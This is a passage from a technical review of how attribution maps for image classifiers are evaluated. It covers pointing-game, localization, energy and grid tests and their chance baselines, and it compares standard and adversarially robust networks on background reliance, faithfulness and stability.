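When several pixels tie for the highest score, some software counts a hit if any of them lies on the object. This helps methods such as LIME that give every pixel in a patch the same score. In *Playing the network backward*, picking one of the tied pixels at random removed most of LIME's advantage.

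Weakly supervised localization tests whether the map covers the whole object. The experimenter keeps the pixels above some threshold, draws the tightest box around the largest connected patch, and compares this box $\hat{B}$ with the human-drawn box $B$. The map is correct if

$$\frac{|\hat{B} \cap B|}{|\hat{B} \cup B|} > 0.5$$

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, added the energy score, which is the share of the map's attribution that falls inside the box. With $a_i$ as the attribution of pixel $i$, and counting only positive values, it is

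$$E = \frac{\sum_{i \in B} \max(a_i, 0)}{\sum_i \max(a_i, 0)}$$

### What a map can score by chance

If a box covers 40 per cent of the image, a random pixel falls inside it 40 per cent of the time, and a map with the same value everywhere has an energy score of 0.40. The 15-pixel margin makes the pointing game easier still, because it can enlarge a square box from 40 to 59 per cent of a 224 × 224-pixel image.

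Always pointing at the centre works much better than pointing at random. If a square box covers more than a quarter of a square image, its sides are longer than half the image's sides, so it contains the centre wherever it is. A randomly placed square that covers 16 per cent of the image still contains the centre 44 per cent of the time. Photographers also tend to put their subject in the middle.

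Zhang's team measured this baseline on two collections of everyday scenes, VOC07 and COCO. Pointing at the centre scored 69.5 per cent on VOC07 and 27.7 per cent on COCO, compared with 79.3 and 42.6 per cent for the input gradient of a standard GoogLeNet. On CNN-S, an improved AlexNet, layer-wise relevance propagation scored 68.1 per cent on VOC07, less than the centre. On a harder subset of VOC07, in which the objects covered less than a quarter of the image and another kind of object was present, the centre scored 42.6 per cent and the gradient 61.4.

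The localization test has a similar baseline, a blurry blob in the middle of every image, which Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) scored in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*. The blob was correct for 52.5 per cent of ImageNet photographs, while CAM, the predecessor of GradCAM, averaged 63.5 per cent over three networks. The blob does well because thresholding it produces a centred square, and *On Label Granularity and Object Localization* (2022) notes that this square can be any size, depending on the threshold. A centred square covering half the image overlaps enough to count as correct for any centred square object that covers at least a quarter of the image.

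A score of 50 or even 70 per cent may therefore mean little by itself. But the baselines depend only on the images, so they are the same for a standard and a robust network tested on the same images.

### Robust networks do better with gradient-based maps

Nourelahi and colleagues used both the pointing game and the localization test to compare standard and robust networks. They left out photographs in which the box covered more than half the image, so a random pixel would hit the box at most half the time.

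On images that both networks classified correctly, the robust networks scored significantly higher on both tests with the three gradient-based methods, while CAM-based and perturbation-based methods showed no significant difference. On a random sample of images, the standard networks did better with perturbation-based methods, perhaps because the robust networks misclassified more images.

The advantage also varied between architectures. The table gives the average score over eight attribution methods, in per cent:

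| Architecture | Pointing game, standard | Pointing game, robust | Localization, standard | Localization, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.0 | 77.5 | 43.8 | 41.8 |
| GoogLeNet | 84.6 | 84.3 | 50.9 | 52.6 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 83.4 | 83.6 | 50.3 | 50.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 80.1 | 84.6 | 46.1 | 53.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.4 | 84.8 | 45.7 | 52.1 |

Robust training clearly helped ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161 but made little difference to the other three. The two AdvProp networks scored 83.3 and 78.5 per cent on the pointing game, and the standard ResNet-50 scored between them.

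The input gradient averaged 47.0 per cent on localization across the ten standard and robust networks, less than Choe's centred blob. But the two studies used different images, and a centred blob may do worse once the largest objects are excluded. Nourelahi's team didn't test a centred blob, so we can't tell whether the gradients beat it.

The pointing game and the localization test largely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.82. Their correlations with deletion and insertion ranged from −0.10 to 0.18, so a high score against boxes can't replace evidence about the effect of removing pixels. The weak correlations don't show which tests are flawed, because deletion and insertion mostly tracked the networks' confidence in this study.

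### Why GradCAM and RISE barely benefit

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, point out that GradCAM explains only the part of the network after the last convolutional layer, which is much easier than tracing a score back to the pixels. When they applied integrated gradients and gradient times input at that same layer of standard networks, both methods located the relevant part of the image about as well as GradCAM, but they did poorly at the input. Much of the noise in a standard model's gradient therefore seems to come from the earlier layers. GradCAM skips those layers, so robust training has less noise to remove from its maps.

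RISE hides large parts of the image, so tiny, steep oscillations in the score hardly affect its attributions. In the sine classifier, for example, setting inputs to zero identifies $x$ as the most important input even before training shrinks the sine terms.

Another, more mundane explanation is that Nourelahi's team tuned the perturbation-based methods separately for each network. For RISE, the best mask size was 6 or 7 for the standard networks but 3 or 4 for the robust ones, so the robust networks' masks were coarser. With the same settings throughout, the team might have found a difference between the networks.

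If GradCAM and RISE locate the object equally well in both kinds of network, the networks probably rely on roughly the same regions of these photographs. Robust training would then mostly have made the gradient better at showing those regions, which would be a gain in faithfulness. But two networks can use different details inside the same box. Correlating each network's gradient map with its own RISE map would be a more direct test and wouldn't require boxes.

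### More energy in the box, but no better localization

Wang and colleagues, who proposed the decision-boundary explanation of robust gradients, compared a standard ResNet-50 with one trained against $\ell_2$ attacks with a budget of 3. They used 1,500 correctly classified photographs from ImageNette, with boxes covering less than 80 per cent of the image. Besides the energy score, they computed a localization score that differs from the test above. It measures the overlap between the box $B$ and the set $Z$ of all pixels with positive attribution:

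$$\text{Loc} = \frac{|Z \cap B|}{|Z \cup B|}$$

| Method | Energy, standard | Energy, robust | Loc, standard | Loc, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Gradient times input | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Boundary-based integrated gradients | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

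Robust training raised the energy score for every method but hardly changed the localization score. Three made-up maps, each with a box covering half the image, show how this can happen. In the first two maps, a random half of the pixels have positive values. In the third, a fifth of the pixels in the box have positive values and all other pixels are zero.

| | Same size of values everywhere | Values 1.5 times as large in the box | Only a fifth of the box marked |
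|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Loc | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Pointing game | Hit half the time | Hit | Hit |

The first two maps come close to the real results for the input gradient. Localization counts a barely positive pixel as much as a strongly positive one, so it doesn't reflect the larger values in the box. Wang's team also measured the share of attribution inside the box that was positive, which for the input gradient was half in both networks. Robust training apparently made the gradient larger on the object relative to the background without changing the balance of positive and negative values.

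Wang's localization score is a poor test of plain gradients. A positive derivative means that brightening the pixel raises the class score, so the gradient on a black dog may well be mostly negative. Nourelahi's team used a test that chooses the best threshold, so larger values inside the box can improve the result, which may be why robust networks did better on it.

The energy scores also need a baseline. Random signs would produce a localization score of 0.33 if the boxes covered about half the image. In that case, the standard gradient's energy score of 0.47 is no better than that of a uniform map, and the robust gradient's 0.60 is a modest improvement. SmoothGrad achieved about 60 per cent of that improvement on the standard network without retraining. Rao's team got a large improvement just by blurring. On a standard VGG11, heavily blurred integrated-gradients maps located the relevant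 part of the image better than GradCAM did. Some of the robust gradient's lead may therefore come from lower noise, and blurring both networks' maps before scoring them would show how much.

Some real maps also resemble the third made-up map. Zhang's team developed a method that subtracts the evidence against a class from the evidence for it, so that the map marks only the most distinctive part of an object. On GoogLeNet, the subtraction raised the pointing-game score on VOC07 from 79.3 to 85.1 per cent. But when the team used the maps to draw boxes on ImageNet, the subtraction raised the error rate from 38.7 to 57.0 per cent. If a network uses only an animal's face, a map that correctly marks only the face would also do badly on the box test, because it leaves out the rest of the animal.

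RISE had the best average pointing-game score in Nourelahi's study, at 91.4 per cent, but the lowest energy score of the eight methods in *Score-CAM*, at 36.3 per cent. The two studies used different networks and images, but the conflict makes sense because RISE averages random masks, which gives nearly every pixel some positive attribution even if the peak is in the right place.

### The model has to use the object

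All of these tests assume that the network uses an object's own pixels to recognise it. Nourelahi's team state this assumption explicitly. Wang's team also make it, but acknowledge that many boxes miss relevant objects or include too much besides them.

Zhang's team give examples of what happens when the assumption fails. Their map for "sink" pointed at a faucet, which they count as an error and attribute to sinks and faucets usually appearing together. If the network does recognise sinks by their faucets, the map is right and should not count as a miss in the pointing game. In another photograph, the map for "father" concentrated on the child. Here the team concluded instead that the network may rely on a child being present to recognise a father.

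Choe's team proved that perfect knowledge of the class probabilities may not be enough to locate an object. Suppose we score each patch of a photograph by the probability that an image containing such a patch shows a duck. The score might be 0.95 for a duck's head, 0.6 for water and 0.5 for a duck's feet, since ducks in photographs are often on water with their feet hidden. Any threshold low enough to include the feet also includes the water, so no threshold can separate the whole duck from its background, even though the scores are correct.

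A faithful map can fail a box test, and an edge detector may pass one without using the network, so *Sparks of Explainability* treats the pointing game as a measure of plausibility. A pointing game score is evidence about faithfulness only if a separate experiment shows that the network uses what is in the box.

A comparison of standard and robust models should measure each network's reliance on the background separately, because adversarial training may change it. Suppose a standard network gets 60 per cent of its evidence from the object and a robust one gets 75 per cent. Two perfectly faithful maps would then have energy scores of 0.60 and 0.75, even though neither map is more accurate. The simplest check is to cover the background and measure how much the class score changes, but this produces the same kind of unfamiliar image as deletion.

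None of this matters if the goal is just to find the object. *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment* (2019), for example, uses gradient maps to draw boxes around birds and includes adversarially trained networks in its experiments. But Choe and colleagues report that a centred blob is correct for 59.7 per cent of the photographs in that bird dataset, so a useful map has to beat that figure.

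### Several photographs in one grid

The grid pointing game doesn't need human-drawn boxes. The experimenter arranges $n \times n$ photographs of different classes in a grid, computes a map for one of the classes, and measures how much of the positive attribution falls on the right photograph:

$$L_i = \frac{P_i}{P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_{n^2}}$$

Here $P_j$ is the total positive attribution on photograph $j$, and photograph $i$ shows the chosen class. A uniform map scores $1/n^2$, which is 0.25 for the 2 × 2 grids that Rao and colleagues used. A blob in the middle of the grid also scores 0.25, and the size of the object no longer affects the baseline. The test also allows for networks that use the background. If a network recognises ducks by the water, a map that marks the water still scores well because the water is in the duck's photograph.

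Rao's team found that, for standard networks, the positive values of gradient-based maps at the input were nearly as likely to fall on the wrong photographs as on the right one. This leaves robust networks plenty of room to do better.

The game still assumes that the other photographs contain no evidence for the class. To make this more likely, Rao's team used only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99 per cent confidence, but this isn't always enough. In one grid with two breeds of dog, the map for one breed also marked the other dog. The two breeds share many features, so the network may have used both dogs as evidence.

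The team therefore designed a stricter version called DiFull, which processes each photograph separately so that the others can't affect the class score. Any attribution on the other photographs must then be wrong. When the same class appeared twice, GradCAM marked both photographs, although only one could affect the score. But DiFull can't distinguish a robust network's gradients from a standard network's. The derivative with respect to a disconnected photograph is exactly zero in any network, so plain gradients always get a nearly perfect score.

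More recent studies still use the grid game. *How to Probe* (2025) pairs it with the energy score, and *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) combines it with a guarantee that parts of the map stay the same under small changes to the image. In the latter study, maps from the input gradient and guided backpropagation, applied at the networks' final layer, were the most stable but located the right photograph no better than chance. This shows that a stable map can be inaccurate, though the result concerns the stability of maps rather than of classifiers.

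Rao's networks had standard training. The closest evidence on adversarially trained networks comes from BlockMNIST, whose two-block images resemble a small grid. The robust networks' gradients stayed mostly on the digit. The robust ResNet-50 in Nourelahi's study had an average confidence of only 0.56, so few photographs would pass the 99 per cent confidence filter, and those might be unusually easy. Lowering the threshold would admit more photographs that contain evidence for another class in the grid.

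One could avoid the filter by measuring each photograph's influence directly. The experimenter would replace one photograph in the grid with another, record how much the class score changes, and repeat this for every position. This would show which photographs affect each network's score, without using grey pixels or assuming which photograph the network should use. The experimenter could then compare each network's attribution map with the influences measured for that network.

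## Where looking right and being faithful come apart

If a network recognises ships by the water around them, a faithful attribution map has to mark the water. The map will look wrong to most people and fail the pointing game, but a map that marked the ship would be false. Plausibility and faithfulness can therefore occur in any combination:

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Looks right** | A robust network's gradient marks the digit in BlockMNIST, and the network uses the digit | A map marks the ship, but the network uses the water |
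| **Looks wrong** | A map marks the water, and the network uses the water | A standard network's gradient is scattered over a chest X-ray and misses the planted patch that the network uses |

### Networks that read the background

RIVAL10 is a set of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, with a hand-drawn outline of the object in each. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, built it to compare how much networks depend on the object and on the background. They added random noise to one or the other, at seven strengths, and measured accuracy. If $a_{bg}$ is the accuracy with a noisy background, $a_{fg}$ the accuracy with a noisy object, and $\bar{a}$ the mean of the two, the relative foreground sensitivity is

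$$\text{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg} - a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar{a},\, 1 - \bar{a})}$$

RFS is the accuracy with a noisy background minus the accuracy with a noisy object, divided by the largest gap that two accuracies with the same mean could have. For example, accuracies of 80 per cent with a noisy background and 40 per cent with a noisy object give an RFS of 0.5. A negative RFS means that noise in the background lowers accuracy more than noise in the object does.

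ResNets trained against $\ell_2$ attacks had the lowest RFS of any group in the study, much lower than that of standard ResNets. They were also among the networks that lost the most accuracy when the team painted the backgrounds grey. Yet GradCAM maps overlapped with the object about equally well for most network types, so they showed little of this difference. The maps were more useful for finding individual cases. Those that aligned worst with the object highlighted water in pictures of ships, and branches or feeders in pictures of birds.

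The team published the RFS averages only as charts, but *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) gives exact figures for a similar test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. It replaces the object outlines with soft masks of "core" regions, which show parts of the object, and calls the result relative core sensitivity (RCS). On average, RCS was 0.44 for standard ResNets and 0.38 for robust ones. The figures for ResNet-50 show where the drop comes from:

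| ResNet-50 | Accuracy, no noise | Noise outside the core | Noise on the core | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.2% | 84.5% | 57.6% | 0.46 |
| Robust, $\ell_2$ budget 1 | 91.7% | 84.6% | 56.1% | 0.48 |
| Robust, $\ell_2$ budget 3 | 82.0% | 76.9% | 56.3% | 0.31 |

With a budget of 1, the robust network scored slightly higher than the standard one, and the same was true of ResNet-18. The whole decrease came from the networks trained with a budget of 3. On RIVAL10, the budget made little difference.

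### Is sensitivity to noise a fair measure of reliance?

These tests rely on the fact that noise in a region can't affect a network that doesn't use the region. But a drop in accuracy doesn't show that the network was using what was there before the noise. In the ten-coordinate example from the BlockMNIST study, an empty coordinate contributes nothing to the score, but putting a contradictory signal there cancels the score. Noise could similarly lower a network's accuracy by adding false evidence to a background the network had ignored.

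The normalisation is also a problem because it treats 100 per cent as the highest possible accuracy, while a network that gets 82 per cent of clean images right will hardly do better with noise in the background. If background noise had done no harm to the ResNet-50 with a budget of 3, its accuracy under that noise would have been 82.0 instead of 76.9 per cent, and its RCS would have been 0.42, still below the standard network's 0.46. The robust network could have matched the standard one only if noise on the core had hurt it more.

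An alternative is to add up the accuracy lost to both kinds of noise and calculate the share lost to noise outside the core. For ResNet-50, this share was 18 per cent for the standard network and 16 per cent for the robust one with a budget of 3. For ResNet-18, it rose from 15 to 20 per cent. These figures show no consistent effect of adversarial training. The ceiling matters less on RIVAL10, where every network in the main comparison got more than 90 per cent of clean images right.

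Some evidence that classifiers use the background comes from a test without noise. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* also examines a robust ResNet-50's internal features, which human annotators had labelled as showing the object or something else. In 84 classes, images that the network wrongly put in the class activated the "something else" features more strongly, and the object features less strongly, than images that belonged there. For example, the network called a fireboat an airship, apparently because of a cloudy sky. But such features can also help, as when the network recognised a matchstick that was mostly outside the picture because the flame was visible.

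### Swapping backgrounds

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) provide the best evidence in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*. They tested networks on two existing datasets that place objects on new backgrounds. ImageNet-9 has nine broad classes, and its new backgrounds come either from another image of the same class or from a random image. A network that relies on backgrounds does worse with the random ones. They tested 20 robust ResNets, half trained against $\ell_2$ attacks and half against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, with five attack budgets for each type.

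With random backgrounds, a standard ResNet-50 lost 9.7 per cent of its accuracy, and one trained with an $\ell_2$ budget of 5 lost 18.9 per cent. Nine of the ten $\ell_2$-trained networks lost more percentage points than the corresponding standard network, but only five of the ten $\ell_\infty$-trained networks did. On Waterbirds, which shows land birds and water birds on matching or mismatched backgrounds, all ten $\ell_2$-trained networks and six of the ten $\ell_\infty$-trained networks lost more than the corresponding standard network.

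Robust networks are less accurate, but that can explain at most part of why they rely more on backgrounds. The $\ell_\infty$-trained networks relied less on backgrounds than their $\ell_2$ counterparts, even though both had roughly the same ImageNet accuracy.

The team explain the difference with a linear model. Their formula for its adversarial loss contains the penalty $\epsilon\|\theta\|_q$, where $\theta$ holds the weights. The norm is $\ell_2$ for an $\ell_2$ attack and $\ell_1$ for an $\ell_\infty$ attack. Suppose an object feature equals the quantity to be predicted, and a background feature always has the same value. The model can then use either feature or both, and its predictions on clean data will be perfect as long as the two weights add up to 1. An attacker with budget $\epsilon$ can shift the output by these amounts:

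| Weights (object, background) | $\ell_2$ attack | $\ell_\infty$ attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | $\epsilon$ | $\epsilon$ |
| 0.5, 0.5 | $0.71\,\epsilon$ | $\epsilon$ |

A model that uses both the object and the background is harder to fool with an $\ell_2$ attack, because the attacker has to split the perturbation between two features. This doesn't help against an $\ell_\infty$ attacker, who can change both features by the full $\epsilon$. Relying on the background does help against an $\ell_\infty$ attacker if the background feature varies more than the object feature. For example, if the background feature is always three times as large, a weight of one third on it alone gives the same predictions as a weight of one on the object feature, but the attacker can shift the output by only $\epsilon/3$.

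Real backgrounds aren't separated from objects this neatly, and the theory doesn't explain why some $\ell_\infty$-trained networks relied on backgrounds less than standard ones. Still, the experiments are good evidence that $\ell_2$ training, especially with a large budget, makes ImageNet classifiers rely more on the background.

### More background, but better box scores

This seems to conflict with the box tests, in which the gradients of robust networks stay closer to the object. Differences between the networks probably don't explain it, because Wang's comparison and the RIVAL10 study both used a ResNet-50 trained against $\ell_2$ attacks with a budget of 3. In Wang's comparison, that network's gradient had the higher energy score.

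The two findings are compatible if the standard network's gradient understates how much it uses the object. The energy scores below are Wang's, while the true shares are invented:

| | Standard | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| True share of the evidence that comes from the object | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Share of the gradient inside the box | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Error | 0.33 | 0.10 |

In this example, the robust network's gradient is more faithful because it matches what its own network relies on much more closely. But comparing the two maps would suggest that robust training made the network rely more on the object, when it actually made the network rely on it less. Greater faithfulness within each model therefore doesn't make it safe to compare maps between models.

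Santos, Zanchettin and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial training and attribution methods enable evaluation of robustness and interpretability*, drew the kind of conclusion that this example gives reason to doubt. They outlined the objects in 1,200 photographs from STL-10, a ten-class dataset, and divided the mean attribution of each object's pixels by that of the background pixels. Across three architectures, this ratio was higher for adversarially trained networks than for standard ones with five of six attribution methods, all except guided backpropagation. With the input gradient, integrated gradients and gradient times input, the ratio also rose with the robust networks' confidence. They took this as a sign that these three methods can identify networks that are right for the right reasons.

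Santos and colleagues acknowledge that their results could be read as contradicting the RIVAL10 study, but object that its main comparison has no error bars and includes too few robust ResNets. The later tests on 20 robust networks largely answer the second objection. A bigger problem is that the two studies measured different things. Moayeri's teams changed the image and observed the network's output, while Santos and colleagues looked only at attribution maps. Using the maps to infer what a network relies on requires assuming that they are faithful.

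Another of their results suggests that much of the difference between the maps is noise. At the input, the integrated-gradients maps of two standard networks were less alike than those of two robust networks. At deeper layers, the standard networks' maps became more similar, and by the last block they were about as similar as the robust networks' maps. This fits Rao's finding that GradCAM avoids much of the noise by starting from a late layer. It could also mean that the evidence was in the same places for both standard networks, even though their input maps differed.

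### Sparsity and stability are not faithfulness

A map that always marked the top-left pixel would be as sparse as possible and would never change, but it would contain no information about the network. A faithful map may have to be dense because the network uses many pixels, or unstable because the network's derivatives change quickly. In the sine classifier, shifting one useless input by 0.003 changes the score by at most 0.02 but can reverse the sign of the derivative for that input, so a correct gradient map has to change with it.

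Bhusal and colleagues, whose trust ratings and ROAD scores appeared at the start, measured sparsity and stability separately. Besides standard and adversarially trained networks, they tested adversarial training with feature-map smoothing, which adds a small block after the network's first convolutional or residual block. The block blurs each channel of the feature map $A$ with a Gaussian filter $G$, mixes the channels, and adds the result to the original:

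$$A + \mathrm{Conv}_{1\times1}(G(A))$$

The idea is to remove rapid spatial fluctuations that would otherwise pass into the gradient.

The team measured sparsity with the Gini index and stability in two ways. Input-side stability is the SSIM between the maps of an image and of a noisy copy that gets the same prediction. Output-side stability compares the change in the map with the change in the logits $z$. For a map $\phi$, its measure is

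$$\text{ROS} = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\| \dfrac{\phi(x) - \phi(x')}{\phi(x)} \right\|}{\max\big(\|z(x) - z(x')\|,\, \epsilon_{\min}\big)}$$

where $x'$ ranges over nearby images with the same prediction, the division by $\phi(x)$ is pixel by pixel, and $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. A high ROS means that the map can change a lot while the logits barely move. These are the results for the input gradient:

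| | Standard | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini, Fashion-MNIST | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Gini, CIFAR-10 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Gini, ImageNette | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| ROS, Fashion-MNIST | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| ROS, CIFAR-10 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ROS, ImageNette | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser and improved input-side stability on all three datasets, but it made ROS worse. Smoothing kept the maps sparse, improved input-side stability further and recovered some of the loss in ROS, though only a negligible amount on CIFAR-10. Integrated gradients followed a similar pattern.

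The loss of output-side stability may come partly from the ROS formula, which divides the relative change in the map by the change in the logits. Suppose the same perturbation changes two networks' maps by the same relative amount, 0.2, but moves the logits by 2 in the standard network and by 0.5 in the robust one. ROS is then 0.1 for the standard network and 0.4 for the robust one, although the maps are equally stable. We would expect this effect because adversarial training is designed to make the outputs move less. Dividing by $\phi(x)$ also penalizes sparse maps, which have many pixels near zero, because a pixel whose attribution goes from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as much as one that goes from 1 to 2. Reporting the numerator and denominator separately would show how much the maps themselves changed.

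Faithfulness did not closely follow sparsity or stability. On Fashion-MNIST, adversarial training raised the input gradient's Gini index by 0.20 but left its ROAD score almost unchanged. Adding smoothing raised the gradient's ROAD score on ImageNette from 0.13 to 0.19, with hardly any change in sparsity. On Fashion-MNIST, however, it lowered the ROAD score of integrated gradients from 0.31 to 0.28.

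### Stability depends on the network too

In the December 2025 version of *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti and colleagues compared the stability of attribution methods on well-trained networks and on poorly trained ones, which had seen their training data only once or twice. On CIFAR-10, the well-trained network was 83.9 per cent accurate and the poorly trained one 56.9 per cent. An existing measure of sensitivity to input changes ranked the methods differently on the two kinds of network. Integrated gradients came last on the well-trained CIFAR-10 network and fourth on the poorly trained one. On chest X-rays, guided backpropagation fell from third place to last.

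The team's own measure compares maps only between images to which the network responds similarly. For each test image, they train a generative network to produce variants that look like the original, get the same prediction and have a similar logit for the predicted class. The score is the average $\ell_2$ distance between the maps. The methods ranked in the same order on both networks.

That consistency is less impressive than it sounds, partly because the measure uses raw distances. A method that produces small values will look stable on any network. The team also let the logit differ by up to 5, which can change the odds of the predicted class by a factor of about 150 if the other logits stay the same, so it is debatable whether a network treats two such images as similar.

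In their comparison of stability with faithfulness, SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but had the lowest fidelity, measured with the same kind of correlation as μFidelity. Integrated gradients and gradient times input were less stable but had higher fidelity. Some of this difference probably comes from the fidelity test, since removing a pixel favours methods that multiply by the pixel's value, as Picard's team proved for linear models. Even so, stability clearly can't be used as a measure of fidelity. None of these networks had adversarial training, but the problem with the older measure applies to robust networks as well. If a robust network's map is more stable, the cause may be the network and not the attribution method.

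### What trust ratings can show

Bhusal and colleagues also asked their 65 students about the smoothed networks. Each student rated three maps per image, one from each kind of network, for ten Fashion-MNIST and ten CIFAR-10 images. Smoothing raised the average rating for sufficient information from 2.99 to 3.33 out of 5, but trust in the classification rose only from 3.08 to 3.14. When the students saw the three maps side by side, 58 per cent found the smoothed network's map the most comprehensible, compared with 27 per cent for the adversarially trained network's and 15 per cent for the standard network's.

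These ratings are good evidence that people find the maps easier to read, which matters for using them, but not that the maps are faithful to the network. One student praised a smoothed map because it "better matches the object", which is a judgement about plausibility. If a network had recognised a ship by the water, the same student might well have preferred an unfaithful map that marked the ship.

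The ratings also don't show that the trust was deserved. A study could include wrong predictions and check whether trust falls when the network is wrong. It could also include the output of an edge detector as a control. If students trusted that output as much as the real maps, we could learn little about the network from their ratings. Researchers could come closer to testing whether students had learned something true about the network by asking them to predict how its answer would change when part of the image was covered.

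### Borrowing a map from a robust network

If robust networks have better-looking maps, it is tempting to use those maps to explain a standard network, which is more accurate. Zeng, Kowsar and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Deep Networks Explanations with Robust Attribution Alignment*, did this in two ways. They first took a map from an adversarially trained ResNet-18 and used it directly as the explanation of a standard ResNet-18. They then trained a small "explainer" network $E$ to produce such maps from $h$, the standard network's last convolutional features. The explainer and the classifier $f$ trained together on the loss

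$$L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda\, \| E(h) - g(f', x) \|_2$$

where $g(f', x)$ is the SmoothGrad map of the robust network $f'$.

They tested faithfulness with ROAR, in which lower accuracy after retraining means a better score. These are the results with 80 per cent of the pixels removed:

| Map | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 82.2% | 38.3% |
| Standard network's gradient | 80.0% | 36.8% |
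| SmoothGrad on the standard network | 69.9% | 32.7% |
| Robust network's map | 63.7% | 26.5% |
| Explainer trained on the robust network's maps | 54.9% | 19.8% |
| Explainer trained on the standard network's maps | 81.5% | 37.9% |

ROAR's score doesn't depend on which network a map is supposed to explain, so it can't support Zeng and colleagues' conclusion that a robust network can provide a more faithful explanation of its standard counterpart. The results do show that the map is good at finding pixels that carry label information. The explainer's further advantage may come partly from smoothness, since it enlarges a coarse feature map and smooth masks score better on ROAR.

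The loss also compares the explainer's map only with the robust network's map, never with the standard network's behaviour. If the standard network recognised ships by the water and the robust one by the hull, a successfully trained explainer would mark the hull. Its map would look convincing but give a false account of the standard network. If the cues were swapped, the map would mark the water, and it would be both false and unconvincing.

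The explainer's map changed when the team randomized the last block of the standard network, which they count as passing a sanity check. But the explainer takes its input from that block, so any map computed from it would change, even one showing something irrelevant to the prediction. The team also judged by eye that the plain gradient failed the check, although Adebayo's team found that it passes. Two noisy maps can look alike to a person even if they rank the pixels differently.

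A robust network's maps can also be used to train the standard network itself, changing its gradient instead of adding a separate explainer. The resulting gradient map is at least the network's real gradient. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* tests this approach with core masks that came from the features of a robust ResNet-50. The training penalised a new ResNet-50 for any input gradient outside the core region. Its RCS was 0.633, compared with 0.624 without the penalty, a difference well within the variation between runs. Adding noise alone outside the core region during half of the training batches raised RCS to 0.692, and combining the noise with the penalty raised it to 0.759.

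RCS is an imperfect measure, but its ceiling is less of a concern here because these networks had similar accuracy on clean images. Pushing the gradient off the background apparently did little on its own to stop the network from reacting to the background. A penalty on the gradient constrains only the response to tiny changes, so a network could satisfy it by keeping its score flat around each training image, yet still depend on the water enough that removing it changes the score.

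An attribution map borrowed from another network is useful for finding the object or the label information. Using it to explain the standard network would require testing it on that network, for example by replacing the background in regions the map leaves unmarked and checking that the score stays the same.
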